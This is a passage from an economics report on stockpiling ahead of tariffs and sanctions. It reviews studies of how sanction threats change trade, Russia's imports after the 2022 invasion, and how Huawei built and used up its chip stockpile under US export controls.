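The picture is clearer for individual countries. Imports from Ireland fell to $3.8 billion in December 2025, their lowest since October 2017, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *December 2025 Press Highlights* (2026). That was 88% below the March peak. Imports from Taiwan and Vietnam were the highest on record that month. A general fall in American demand can't explain both the Irish fall and these records, but running down a large stock of Irish medicines can explain the Irish fall. Some of that fall may be permanent, if drug companies moved production or changed the prices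 they charge their own American subsidiaries. But if most of it was due to earlier stockpiling, buyers were still partly using their stocks nine months after the peak, whereas the slump in the inventory model is over in about five months.

That difference is plausible. Importers in the 1990s bought a few days' extra supply to insure against a small chance of a tariff, whereas many buyers in 2025 thought a tariff was almost certain. Medicines are also unusually cheap to store relative to their value.

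RBC's inventory figures suggest a similar timetable for the whole economy, though imports of some goods, such as chemicals from the euro area, fell back within a month.

### What early buying does to prices

Stockpiling raises import prices before a tariff takes effect and makes the later increase smaller. In Riker's example, the rush to import raises the price by 2.3% between the tariff's announcement and its start. Once the tariff is in force, the stored goods add to supply, and the price ends up 13% above its starting level. If storage is too expensive for stockpiling, the price doesn't change until the tariff takes effect, then rises by 17%.

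Shops do not necessarily pass on the savings from importing goods before a tariff. In Riker's model, these goods sell at the new, higher price, and whoever stored them keeps the difference. In the model of Alessandria and colleagues, a firm also sets its price by what another unit of stock is worth to it, not by what it paid for the last one. Another unit is worth less to a firm with a full warehouse, so the firm raises its price gradually as the warehouse empties.

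For 2025, both models imply that consumer prices in the first months of a tariff understate its eventual effect, and that prices should take longest to adjust for the goods with the largest stocks. Prices of medicines and other goods that importers bought far ahead could take most of a year to rise by the full amount. The monthly import values are not enough to test this prediction.

Riker assumes that foreign producers absorb part of the tariff. This may be too optimistic for the United States, given Carreras-Valle and Lee's evidence on import prices in 2018 and 2019. If so, stockpiling saves importers more than it does in his model.

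### From tariffs to bans

The tariff record gives good reason to think buyers will also stock up before a ban. If a 3% chance of paying more was enough to change the timing of imports across 1,812 products, a credible threat of losing the supply altogether should too, at least for goods that store well.

The response to a ban can't be estimated by treating it as a very high tariff and multiplying by 62%, because that figure comes from threats that averaged about one percentage point, and the response flattens as the expected loss grows. The timing also differs. Importers began buying only two or three months before the votes because it was not worth storing more than a little. A buyer that would lose its whole supply may want years of cover, and has to begin as soon as it can find the money and a willing seller.

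Tariff deadlines are also more predictable than most bans. A government that announces a tariff in advance loses some revenue to early buyers but still collects it on later imports. A government that wants to deny a good to a foreign buyer has good reason to act suddenly. Buyers who fear such a ban face a serious threat with no firm date, as buyers did in 1991 and 1992. They are likely to buy steadily over a long period, and a study that looks for a spike before one deadline would miss most of this buying.

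After a tariff takes effect, purchases slump until buyers' stocks run out, and the length of the slump gives some idea of how much they had stored. This slump, known as payback, is the most useful evidence in the tariff cases, but it may not appear after a complete ban. Legal sales fall to zero on the day the ban takes effect and stay there, whether the buyer has enough stock for a month or for three years, so outsiders have to estimate the stock from what the buyer goes on producing.

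## Whether the threat of sanctions raises or lowers trade

A tariff deadline mainly affects buyers, but a threat of sanctions also affects sellers, because a ban could make it illegal to deliver goods they have already built. Sellers may therefore start leaving the market while buyers are still trying to stock up.

Studies disagree about whether the threat of sanctions raises or lowers trade. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) finds that threats raised trade between senders and targets from 1960 to 2009. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the threat of further sanctions lowered Russia's imports after the country invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

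### The gravity model

Most research on sanctions and trade uses the gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the barriers between them. Large economies trade more with each other, and distant ones trade less. Modern versions don't measure size and distance directly. They estimate a usual level of trade for each pair of countries, then adjust it for each exporter and each importer in each year:

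ln(trade) = pair's usual level + exporter's year + importer's year + *β* × threat

The pair's usual level covers fixed factors between two countries, such as distance or a shared language. The yearly adjustments cover whatever affects all of a country's trade at once, such as a recession. *β* measures how far trade between two countries departs from what the other terms predict when one threatens the other with sanctions. Because the model uses logarithms, a *β* of 0.1 means about 10% more trade, and a *β* of −0.86 means 58% less.

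The model cannot control for a shock that affects only one pair of countries in one year, and governments do not issue threats at random. A government may threaten a partner because booming trade between them has caused friction. Trade would then be unusually high in the year of the threat even if nobody was stockpiling. A government may also avoid threats when its own exporters have a lot to lose.

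### Evidence that threats raise trade

Afesorgbor finds that imposed sanctions reduced trade between sender and target, while threatened sanctions increased it, and suggests that buyers in both countries may have been stockpiling. Trade data don't show what happened to the goods after they arrived, so the stockpiling is an inference.

The same contrast appears in food and medicine. An earlier version of the paper, Afesorgbor (2016), notes that the Geneva Convention requires countries to let these goods through even under sanctions. Buyers who trusted that rule would have had little reason to stock up, but stockpiling made sense because imposed sanctions reduced trade in these goods too.

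In the doctoral dissertation *Winning the War*, Allen (2019) separately estimates the effects of threats by exporting and importing countries, using data on 180 countries from 1950 to 2005 and leaving out threats made in trade disputes. When an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target were 43% higher than the model predicts. When an importing country made the threat, trade was 14% higher, which is not statistically significant. Allen takes the first result as evidence that buyers stockpiled because they feared losing a supplier. However, both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

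Stockpiling alone is unlikely to explain an increase of 43%. Over a year, an increase that large would add more than five months of normal imports, averaged across all goods, including perishable ones. American importers added only a few days' supply before the votes on China's tariffs. When the model also accounts for the target's trade with other countries, Allen's estimate falls to 26% and is only weakly significant.

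The treatment of zeros may also inflate the result. Zero has no logarithm, so Allen counts a year without trade as one dollar of trade. If a pair of countries goes from no trade to a million dollars' worth, that counts as a millionfold increase, and a few such pairs can raise the average a lot. This could explain why threats of the harshest sanctions (embargoes and blockades) appear to multiply the exporter's sales to the target about fivefold.

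Allen also finds that threatened countries bought a little over 42% more from their ten largest suppliers outside the dispute. They could have been preparing for sanctions, but part of the increase may come from how Allen chose the suppliers. These were the ten largest in the year beforehand, and a supplier is most likely to make that list when its trade with the threatened country is unusually high. The model compares each pair's trade with that pair's long-run average, so trade with these suppliers would probably have looked above average even without a threat.

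### Russia's imports after the invasion

Egorov and colleagues use Russian customs records of individual shipments, which are much more detailed. They combine these with the lists of goods that nine governments and blocs restricted: the United States, the European Union, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The lists cover about 72,000 restrictions by the end of 2023, with each product from each country counted separately.

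About 87% of these restrictions took effect in March and April 2022. The study examines the rest, which covered about a fifth of the sanctioned trade by value. Sellers had some idea of which restrictions would follow, because the sanctioning governments had promised to escalate if the war continued, and most later restrictions applied to products that another government had already restricted.

Suppose the United States restricted a type of pump in March 2022 and Japan followed a year later. For the year between, the study compares Russia's imports of Japanese pumps with its imports of the same pumps from other countries, which removes the effect of changes in Russian demand for pumps. It also compares them with Russia's imports of other Japanese goods, which removes the effect of anything that changed all Japanese exports to Russia equally. The study measures changes from the period before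 the invasion, when imports of the goods that governments later restricted showed no unusual trend.

Between the invasion and the start of restrictions, imports of these goods were on average 34% lower than the comparison implies. After the restrictions began, they were 47% lower. Much of the decline therefore came while the trade was still legal, when stockpiling would have raised imports.

The percentages probably overstate how much Russia lost. The authors add one to every quantity so they can include months with no imports, which gives a lot of weight to small flows that stop. If a firm ships a tonne of pumps every month and then skips one month in sixteen, its total shipments fall by 6%, but this measure shows a fall of 35%. The direction of the result is more reliable, because the authors reach broadly similar totals when they leave out the months with no trade.

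Imports also fell for goods that stayed legal. If the United States had restricted a pump, a South Korean seller might expect its own government to do the same, even if it never did. The paper looked at imports of products that at least one government had restricted, from sanctioning countries that had not restricted them by the end of 2023. For products first restricted in March 2022, these imports were 34% lower on average. Where the seller's government later restricted the product too, imports were already 45% lower before it did.

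However, for products first restricted in April 2022, the fall in trade in goods that stayed legal lasted only three months. These products account for 59% of the observations on such goods, compared with 27% for the March group, so the long decline was not typical.

In later rounds of sanctions, imports fell more sharply before a restriction, while the effect on goods that stayed legal faded. One suggested explanation is that firms were getting better at predicting which goods governments would restrict. This is tentative because governments did not choose the products in each round at random.

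### The $36 billion estimate

Egorov and colleagues estimate that the escalation of sanctions cost Russia almost $36 billion in imports by the end of 2023. That is about a month and a half of imports at the 2021 rate, or 7% of what Russia would have imported at that rate over the 22 months. About two-thirds of the loss came from goods that stayed legal.

The paper concludes that the threat of escalation did more damage than the escalation itself. This doesn't show that threats did more damage than sanctions as a whole, because the calculation leaves out the direct effect of the restrictions imposed in March and April 2022, which were most of the total. But it includes the fall in legal trade after those restrictions, as sellers in other countries waited to see whether their own governments would join.

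### Signs of stockpiling through third countries

The paper found no stockpiling through direct imports from sanctioning countries, so it looked at eight countries friendly to Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan. Russia's imports of a product from these countries were about 30% higher than the comparison implies before any government had restricted that product, and about 52% higher afterwards. The paper gives these figures as 23% and 34%, but those percentages do not match its logarithms. Most of the extra goods had originally come from sanctioning countries.

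Egorov and colleagues call this stockpiling, but the goods may have gone straight into use. Direct imports of similar goods were falling, and a Russian factory that could no longer buy a German part from Germany might have ordered it through Turkey.

The increase in imports through friendly countries is also less certain than the fall in direct imports. Both sets of estimates could be distorted if the comparison group includes trade that sanctions had already affected. Removing such trade from the comparison makes the fall in direct imports larger, but the increase through friendly countries mostly loses statistical significance. In the dollar totals, imports through friendly countries even show a small loss.

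### Why sellers leave early

In *The Sanctions Dilemma*, Arapova describes both responses to a threat: firms delay trade because political and credit risks have grown, while the target builds up stocks. Egorov and colleagues favour early withdrawal as the explanation for Russia. They suggest that exporters stopped investing in business relationships that might soon become illegal, but describe the exact mechanism as "unclear".

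Even a fairly small risk of a ban can stop a sale. Suppose a seller earns 10 on a machine if it delivers, but loses 50 if a ban comes first and it has to sell the machine elsewhere at a discount. Taking the order is worthwhile only if the chance of a ban before delivery is below one in six. If the chance is 5% a month, the seller should refuse an order for a machine that takes four months to build, because the risk is about 19%, but accept one for a machine it can deliver from its warehouse within a month, when the risk is only 5%.

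Threats of sanctions should therefore stop sales of made-to-order goods first, while buyers can still stock up on standard ones. A buyer can persuade a seller to continue by paying in advance, which shifts the risk to the buyer, but only if the buyer still has a way to pay.

Russian buyers often had trouble paying. Western governments cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, and Visa and Mastercard suspended their services. The European Union closed its airspace to Russia and banned Russian lorries and ships. Some firms left Russia voluntarily, and consumers organised boycotts. All of this could have reduced trade even if nobody had expected further sanctions.

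The study's comparisons remove these effects only if they were the same for all goods from a country. If banks were more reluctant to process payments for electronics than for food, the extra fall in electronics trade would look like a response to the threat of sanctions. The same would happen if the firms that left to protect their reputations mostly sold machinery. Egorov and colleagues do not test these explanations separately.

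Governments might also have preferred to restrict goods that their own firms had already stopped selling, since few exporters would then object. The analysis assumes that governments did not time sanctions this way. The fall in trade in goods that stayed legal supports this assumption, because no government picked those goods for a ban. But that fall could also reflect payment problems or firms leaving for other reasons.

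### The years before sanctions take effect

Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, studied complete trade sanctions that governments imposed and later lifted between 1950 and 2019, covering 795 pairs of countries. While in force, the sanctions reduced trade by 58%, with a margin of error from about 19% to 78%. A more traditional method gives only 38%, but it partly compares newly sanctioned pairs with pairs already under sanctions or recently released from them, whose trade was not normal either.

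Kwon and colleagues find no significant change in trade in the ten years before sanctions began. Some estimates are slightly above zero, as they would be if stockpiling raised trade, but differences of that size could well be due to chance (*p* = 0.129). *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade* (Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2021) had found that trade fell before sanctions officially began. The results may differ because that paper used the traditional method.

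| Study | Trade covered | Before sanctions, or under threat | Once imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afesorgbor | Senders and targets, 1960–2009 | Higher | Lower |
| Allen | 180 countries, 1950–2005 | 43% higher if the exporter makes the threat | 51% lower if the importer imposes sanctions; no clear change if the exporter does |
| Dai and colleagues | Senders and targets | Lower | Lower |
| Kwon and colleagues | Complete trade sanctions, 1950–2019 | No clear change | 58% lower |
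| Egorov and colleagues | Russian imports, 2021–2023 | 34% lower | 47% lower |

Allen uses yearly data, as do Kwon and colleagues, and such data can easily miss a short rush to buy. Suppose a country normally imports 100 units a month but buys 150 a month in the three months before a ban. If the ban starts on 1 January, imports in the previous year are 12.5% above normal, and the rush is visible. If it starts on 1 July, the country imports 750 units in the first half of the year and none in the second. Yearly data then show a 38% fall in the first year of sanctions, which hides the rush.

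Yearly totals can hide a surge, which could explain why Kwon and colleagues find no clear change in trade before sanctions. But yearly totals would not normally turn a fall into a rise, so they don't explain why Afesorgbor and Allen find an increase.

### Threats that nobody carries out

A better explanation may be that the studies measure different kinds of threat. Allen's figures include threats that were never carried out, whereas Kwon and colleagues look only at cases in which sanctions followed. The governments threatening Russia had already imposed thousands of restrictions, so sellers had good reason to believe the threats.

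Buyers and sellers are also likely to react at different levels of risk. In the machine example, the seller refuses a sale only when the chance of a ban before delivery exceeds one in six. A buyer that would lose a lot from a shortage may want extra stock when the chance is only a few per cent, as American importers did before the China votes. A weak threat would then raise trade, because buyers want more and sellers are still willing to supply it, while a strong threat would lower trade because sellers refuse to sell.

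None of these studies tests this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by comparing threats that governments carried out with threats they dropped, but Allen separates threats only by how harsh the sanctions would be. They could also check whether trade fell after a threat lapsed, as it did after the yearly votes on China's tariffs.

The effect also depends on how much sellers want to keep the customer. Many Western firms had reasons to leave Russia regardless of the law, whereas Huawei's chip suppliers stood to lose a large and profitable customer.

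If the explanation is right, a target should stock up while a ban still looks unlikely to its suppliers. Russian importers do not seem to have done so. Egorov and colleagues find no unusual rise in imports of the later-restricted goods before the invasion, although the threat of sanctions was arguably already considerable. However, their method compares goods with one another, so it would miss a build-up across all of Russia's imports.

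## How Huawei built its chip stockpile, 2018 to 2020

Unlike the Russian importers, Huawei started stockpiling early, while most of its suppliers could still sell to it freely. The first clear warning came in April 2018, almost two and a half years before Huawei lost most of its chip supply in September 2020. Its stockpile is easier to study than the oil reserves of Japan and South Africa because Huawei publishes audited accounts that list its inventories.

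Huawei sells telecoms networks and smartphones. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs many of the chips in these products but relied on outside factories to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, made most of the high-end ones, according to Chinascope's *Huawei Placed Emergency Order with TSMC*. The US government could therefore hurt Huawei by blocking sales of American chips to it, or by stopping foreign factories from using American machines to make the chips HiSilicon designed.

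### The warning from ZTE

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying ZTE, another Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaking a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. The ban ended in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a large fine.

The economist Brad Setser argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei’s Chip Stockpiling Bring China’s 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* that this gave China's big electronics importers a strong reason to prepare for sanctions. Huawei reportedly bought more chips than usual in the second half of 2018, which fits the timing. A spokesperson would not confirm that Huawei was stockpiling, but said that all companies have plans to keep their business running.

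Huawei's *2018 Annual Report* states that the company had invested heavily for more than a decade to secure its supplies, and that it held enough spare parts to support the equipment in customers' networks for its whole life. Huawei therefore probably responded to ZTE's troubles by enlarging a reserve it already had.

### Inventories from 2017 to 2020

The table gives Huawei's inventories in billions of yuan (about seven yuan to the dollar). The figures come from Huawei's 2018, 2019 and 2020 reports, except for 2020 sales, which come from the *2021 Annual Report*. Sales for 2017 are calculated from 2018 sales and the 2018 growth rate. The total includes work in progress, equipment on its way to customers, and some contract costs. The last column is raw materials divided by Huawei's average monthly cost of goods sold.

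| End of year | Raw materials | Finished goods | Total | Sales in the year | Raw materials in months of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 604 | 0.8 |
| 2018 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 96.5 | 721 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 58.5 | 52.2 | 167.4 | 859 | 1.5 |
| 2020 | 89.2 | 34.4 | 167.7 | 891 | 2.3 |

Huawei's stock of raw materials, which includes chips it has bought but not yet used, grew by 87% in 2018, 65% in 2019 and 52% in 2020. Its sales grew by 19.5%, 19.1% and 3.8% in the same years. If raw materials had kept pace with sales after 2017, Huawei would have held about 28 billion yuan of them at the end of 2020. It held 61 billion yuan (about $9.4 billion) more.

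Total inventories are a much poorer guide to Huawei's stockpiling than raw materials. The total hardly changed in 2020, the year Huawei added most to its raw materials, because a fall in finished goods and other items offset the 31 billion yuan increase.

The estimate of 61 billion yuan has several weaknesses. The accounts do not separate chips from other raw materials, such as screens, batteries and casings. Huawei was also launching equipment for 5G, the new generation of mobile networks, and would have needed more parts in 2018 and 2019 even without the threat of sanctions. But the 2020 figure is from more than three months after deliveries stopped, so the stock of chips was probably larger in September. The accounts also exclude the value of parts Huawei had already written off.

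The 2.3 months of cover in the table is an average across all Huawei's products, and their cost includes labour and parts that were never scarce. Huawei could hold many more months' supply of the few chips it most feared losing. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) expected its chip stock to run out in the first half of 2021.

Huawei's stock of raw materials grew by 16 billion yuan in 2018, 23 billion in 2019 and 31 billion in 2020. In the storage models described earlier, purchases accelerate when buyers know the date of a cut-off. Huawei did not know of a date until May 2020, but each American measure made a cut-off more likely, which was also a reason to hold more stock.

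### Does the buying show in China's trade data?

Huawei accounted for 8 to 9% of world demand for chips even without stockpiling, according to an analyst whom Setser quotes. Buying on that scale might show up in China's imports, so Setser looked for it there.

China's imports of manufactured goods had grown more slowly than its exports since 2004, because Chinese factories were replacing foreign components with their own. In recent years, its imports from Asian countries that export electronic components had also grown more slowly than its electronics exports. Stockpiling chips would raise imports relative to exports, because the chips would enter the country without leaving again inside phones. In 2017 and 2018, both kinds of imports did grow somewhat faster than the trend.

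Setser treats this as weak support. Chip prices rose over the same period, so China may have paid more without buying many more chips, and a proper test would have to adjust for prices. Huawei's stockpiling also started from a base of only about $20 billion, too small to have a large effect on China's trade balance. And the imports began to outpace the trend in 2017, before the ban on ZTE.

Huawei's accounts also cast doubt on reports that in 2018 it had stored between three months' and a year's worth of chips. If it spent $20 billion a year on chips, a year's supply would have cost more than its entire inventory, which was worth about $14 billion. Three months' supply would have cost $5 billion, nearly the value of all its raw materials. Its raw materials grew by about $2.4 billion that year, and only part of that increase can have been stockpiled chips. The reports may be right about particular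 chips, but their figures are probably too high for chips in general.

### The Entity List and the gap it left

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. Sellers then needed a licence to send Huawei anything made in America, or any foreign product with more than a set share of controlled American content. The department added another 46 affiliates in August.

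A chip that HiSilicon designed and TSMC made in Taiwan could fall outside these limits, so Huawei lost some American parts but could keep buying from its most important chipmaker for another year. US officials came to see this as a loophole. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Imposes Additional Trade Restrictions on Huawei* reports their complaint that Huawei was undermining the Entity List by using factories that relied on American technology.

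The listing gave Huawei a strong reason to stockpile, and the company was still able to do so. Its total inventories grew by 73% in 2019. In March 2020 Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the company had large-scale reserves to meet customers' demand, according to China Banking News' *Huawei’s Sales Revenues Rise 19.1% YoY in 2019*.

Some of the inventory growth in 2019 may not have been deliberate. Finished goods doubled, adding 26 billion yuan, more than raw materials did, and some of them may have been hard to sell abroad. Huawei's sales rose by 36% in China that year, but barely grew in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and fell by 14% in the rest of Asia. Raw materials are therefore the better measure of stockpiling, although finished phones and base stations are also a way of storing chips.

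### How the rule of May 2020 worked

The United States closed most of the gap on 15 May 2020 by extending its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with certain American technology. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) gives the details. A foreign factory now needed an American licence to supply a chip if three conditions held:

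- Huawei or a listed affiliate had designed the chip.
- The factory made or tested it with essential equipment that was itself a product of specified American technology.
- The factory knew that the chip was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate.

A phone processor designed in China and made in Taiwan could therefore need an American licence even if it contained no American parts. The same was true of chips made on non-American equipment, as long as that equipment was produced with the specified American technology. A separate provision covered chip designs that Huawei created with American software.

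Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, provided the chips were not already subject to American controls. For example, it could buy a processor from MediaTek of Taiwan, even if TSMC had made it on the same machines.

### What the savings clause allowed

The rule took effect on the day the government announced it, but a savings clause exempted goods already in production. A factory needed no licence to ship chips designed by Huawei if it had started making them before 15 May and exported them before the end of 14 September. Huawei therefore had four months to receive those chips, but new orders for its designs required a licence immediately.

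The amount it could receive depended on how long a chip takes to make. Factories make chips in batches on discs of silicon called wafers. Suppose TSMC starts the same number of wafers for Huawei every month, and each takes *T* months to finish. On 15 May it has *T* months' worth of wafers in production, and it can ship those that are ready within four months. Huawei therefore receives

the smaller of *T* and 4 months' worth of chips.

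If a wafer takes three months to make, Huawei gets three months' worth of wafers, and the clause's final month adds nothing. If it takes six months, Huawei gets four months' worth, because the wafers TSMC started most recently miss the deadline. Huawei could increase the total only by getting TSMC to start more wafers before 15 May. With a three-month production time, starting 50% more wafers from mid-February would have raised the final deliveries from 3 to 4.5 months' worth.

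One company asked the government to extend the clause to six months, to allow for a more realistic production cycle. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, refused in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). It had consulted many producers about the clause's length, and no others had asked for more time. In the example, extra time helps only if chips take more than four months to make, which may be why the others did not ask.

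### The last orders at TSMC

Press reports about Huawei's last orders conflict. Gizchina's *Huawei places a $700 million order with TSMC to produce 5/7nm chips* (2020), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reported an order for TSMC's two most advanced types of chip. According to Chinascope, a Chinese technology site dated the order to 18 May, but sources in Japan said TSMC had refused it.

The date of the order matters more than the amount, because the savings clause covered only chips already in production on 15 May. TSMC would have needed a licence to deliver Huawei's own chips from an order placed on 18 May. An order from before 15 May would qualify only if TSMC had started work on it by then. The Taipei Times (2020) repeated a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei but could still ship earlier ones by mid-September. That was broadly right,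 but it left out the requirement that production had begun.

Asia Business Daily's *Huawei Focuses on Semiconductor Stockpiling During US Sanctions Grace Period* reports that TSMC dismissed the Nikkei story as a rumour. It also quotes Ma Zhihua, a Chinese industry expert, who thought Huawei had foreseen tighter rules and rushed in orders covering about half a year's supply. If Ma meant the $700 million order, it could not have covered all of Huawei's chips for that long, since at $20 billion a year it would pay for less than two weeks' supply. It might have bought half a year's supply of a few advanced chips.

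TSMC used its newest process to make the processor for Huawei's best phones. Other press reports claim that Huawei ordered 15 million of these processors and received 8.8 million before the deadline. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*, which relied on leaked figures, also put deliveries at under 9 million. Neither Huawei nor TSMC published a number. A shortfall of about two-fifths would make sense if TSMC had not started the rest of the order by 15 May or could not finish it in time.

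Huawei shipped more than 240 million smartphones in 2019. At that rate, 8.8 million processors would have been enough for only about two weeks of total phone production. They would have lasted longer because Huawei used them only in its most expensive phones. Its other phones needed older processors from stock or chips designed by other companies.

The more reliable evidence is less detailed. TSMC confirmed that it would stop shipping to Huawei in September, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September*. *Huawei stockpiling sees Taiwanese exports surge* (Coonan, 2020) attributes much of the August jump in Taiwan's exports to Huawei's rush to buy before the deadline. The best measure of how much Huawei stockpiled is the 31 billion yuan rise in its raw materials during 2020, although that figure covers the whole year and every supplier.

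### The second route closes in August

After May, Huawei turned to chips designed by other companies. The Standard's *Huawei launches chip hunt as TSMC pulls plug*, again citing Nikkei, reports that Huawei was buying 5G phone processors, Wi-Fi chips, radio chips and display drivers from MediaTek, Realtek and other firms. Huawei staff called suppliers at four in the morning. Some suppliers agreed to ship half-finished chips and wafers, presumably so that other firms could complete them after the deadline.

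On 17 August the United States closed this route too. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that some responses to the May rule had pointed out how Huawei could keep buying chips made with American technology. The new version dropped the condition that Huawei had designed the chip. It covered any chip made with the specified technology or equipment if Huawei was a party to the deal or the chip would go into a product that Huawei made or ordered. It also stated that it covered both finished and unfinished wafers. The bureau refused an industry association's request to exempt older types of chip.

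Huawei could legally use this second route for three months, and would have been unwise to count on more. The May rule had invited public comments until 14 July, so it was clear that the government might revise it. By August only four weeks remained before the September deadline, probably too little time to start and finish many new chips.

### Capacity, time and money

TSMC had little room to make more chips for Huawei even before production time became the limit. Gizchina reported that the $700 million order left TSMC working at full capacity, so extra wafers for Huawei would have meant fewer for customers who would still be buying after September. Although Huawei was a large customer, TSMC had little need to take legal risks to keep it. TSMC told investors that losing Huawei was unlikely to reduce its revenue, because other customers would take over the capacity, and it forecast 20% growth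 for the third quarter.

Money seems to have been less of a constraint. Huawei's inventories grew by 71 billion yuan in 2019, but the amount it owed suppliers rose by 45 billion and its borrowing rose by 42 billion, together more than enough to cover the increase.

In 2020, however, the amount Huawei owed on unpaid bills fell by 63 billion yuan, partly because deliveries largely stopped after September, and its advance payments to suppliers tripled to 9 billion. Huawei therefore needed far more cash for its stock than the rise in raw materials suggests. It borrowed another 30 billion yuan and still ended the year with 368 billion in cash and investments, four times the value of its raw materials. These reserves let it keep stockpiling much longer than a firm with less money could have.

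### Stored parts that Huawei could not use

Buying more of whatever was available risked leaving some parts unused. A phone needs a processor, a screen, memory and radio chips, so the part that runs out first limits how many phones a firm can make. A firm that stores twelve months of screens but only six months of processors can't use half of the screens unless it finds another processor. This is much less of a problem for oil reserves, because one barrel can usually replace another.

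Huawei's accounts show that its inventory write-offs rose from 5 million yuan in 2018 to 3.8 billion in 2019 and 11.3 billion in 2020. Huawei attributed the 2020 write-off to raw materials and half-made goods that it might be unable to use because of the American restrictions. That year it also set aside 11.2 billion yuan for losses on purchase contracts that it could not cancel. The two 2020 charges together equalled about a third of that year's net profit.

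Those contracts also suggest that many of Huawei's orders were not inflated, because it had to pay for goods it no longer wanted.

Huawei's write-offs in 2020 equalled about 11% of the average value of the raw materials and unfinished goods it held that year. Interest on its yuan bank loans added another 4 to 5%. Holding this stock therefore cost at least 15% of its value a year, before warehousing and insurance, and more of that came from parts that had lost their use than from interest.

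## What the stockpile did for Huawei after September 2020

Huawei stockpiled chips for both its phones and its network equipment, with very different results. In 2021, the first full year after deliveries stopped, revenue fell by half in its consumer business, which includes phones, and by 7% in its carrier business, which sells equipment to telecoms operators.

The table gives revenue in billions of yuan. The figures come from Huawei's annual reports and results announcements, including Huawei's *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

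| Year | Consumer business | Carrier business | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 467 | 302 | 859 |
| 2020 | 483 | 303 | 891 |
| 2021 | 243 | 281 | 637 |
| 2022 | 214 | 284 | 642 |
| 2023 | 251 | new categories | 704 |

### How long the phone processors lasted

The share of the world's smartphone processors supplied by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon peaked at 16% in the second quarter of 2020, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in TechNode's *Huawei's chip company HiSilicon market share down to 0 in 2022 Q3* (2022). It was 3% a year later and 0.4% a year after that, and it reached zero in the third quarter of 2022, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones*. Counterpoint concluded that Huawei had used up its in-house processors.

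HiSilicon's market shares from October 2020 to June 2022, assuming a smooth decline across the missing quarters, add up to the equivalent of three and a half to four and a half months of sales at the peak rate. Huawei therefore seems to have made about four months' supply last for 21 months. This is only a rough estimate of the original stock, because market share also depends on how many phones rivals sell.

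By the same estimate, Huawei sold more than three-quarters of these processors in the first nine months, which was sensible because processors become outdated quickly. The analyst who expected the stock to run out in the first half of 2021 was nearly right, since Huawei had only enough left after that for a small number of phones.

Huawei kept making phones when its own processors ran short. It got permission to use non-5G versions of Qualcomm's best processors in its P50 and Mate 50 ranges, launched in 2021 and 2022, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei is reportedly all out of its homegrown chips*. Buyers of its expensive phones increasingly had to choose between an ageing processor with 5G and a newer one without it. Huawei's share of Chinese sales of phones with a wholesale price of $400 or more fell from 19% in the second quarter of 2021 to 11% a year later, according to Huawei Update's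 *Huawei ranked third in Q2 2022 China Premium Smartphone Market share*.

### The sale of Honor

Consumer revenue fell partly because Huawei was short of chips and partly because it sold Honor, its budget phone brand, to a Chinese company called Shenzhen Zhixin in November 2020. Huawei's 2021 revenue therefore excluded Honor's sales. The accounts don't list those sales separately, so it isn't possible to say how much of the halving came from losing Honor.

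The sale of Honor was probably in part a response to the chip shortage. It left Huawei with fewer phones to make, so the remaining processors would last longer. An independent Honor might also be able to buy chips that Huawei could not.

In 2021 Huawei recorded a gain of 57.4 billion yuan from selling Honor and a server business, xFusion. The gain was equal to about half of that year's net profit, which rose by 76% even though revenue fell by 29%. Without it, profit before tax would have fallen by about 11%. The buyers were paying in instalments, and the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s 2023 profit more than doubles* lists further gains from the Honor sale among the reasons for Huawei's high profit in 2023. Huawei's profits in these years are therefore a poor measure of how well the stockpile worked.

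### Losing Google

Huawei also lost Google's Android services on its new phones after the Entity List decision of May 2019, and no stock of chips could replace them. A phone maker can't stockpile such services, because it needs Google's continuing cooperation for each new model. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, Fortune, 2021) reports that the phones quickly lost their appeal outside China. Huawei's shipments abroad were 41% lower in the last quarter of 2020 than a year earlier.

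That quarter came after the chip deadline, so the figure reflects both problems. Huawei may have kept its scarce processors for Chinese customers. Its revenue by region helps separate the effects, though it covers all of Huawei's businesses.

| Region | Change in revenue, 2020 | Change in revenue, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| China | +15% | −31% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | −12% | −27% |
| Americas | −24% | −26% |

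In 2020 Huawei could get chips for most of the year, and its revenue grew in China but fell abroad. This pattern fits the loss of Google's services, which phones sold in mainland China don't use. Foreign bans on Huawei's network equipment and the pandemic probably also contributed to the fall abroad. In 2021 revenue fell about as steeply in China as abroad, which fits a shortage of chips and the sale of Honor.

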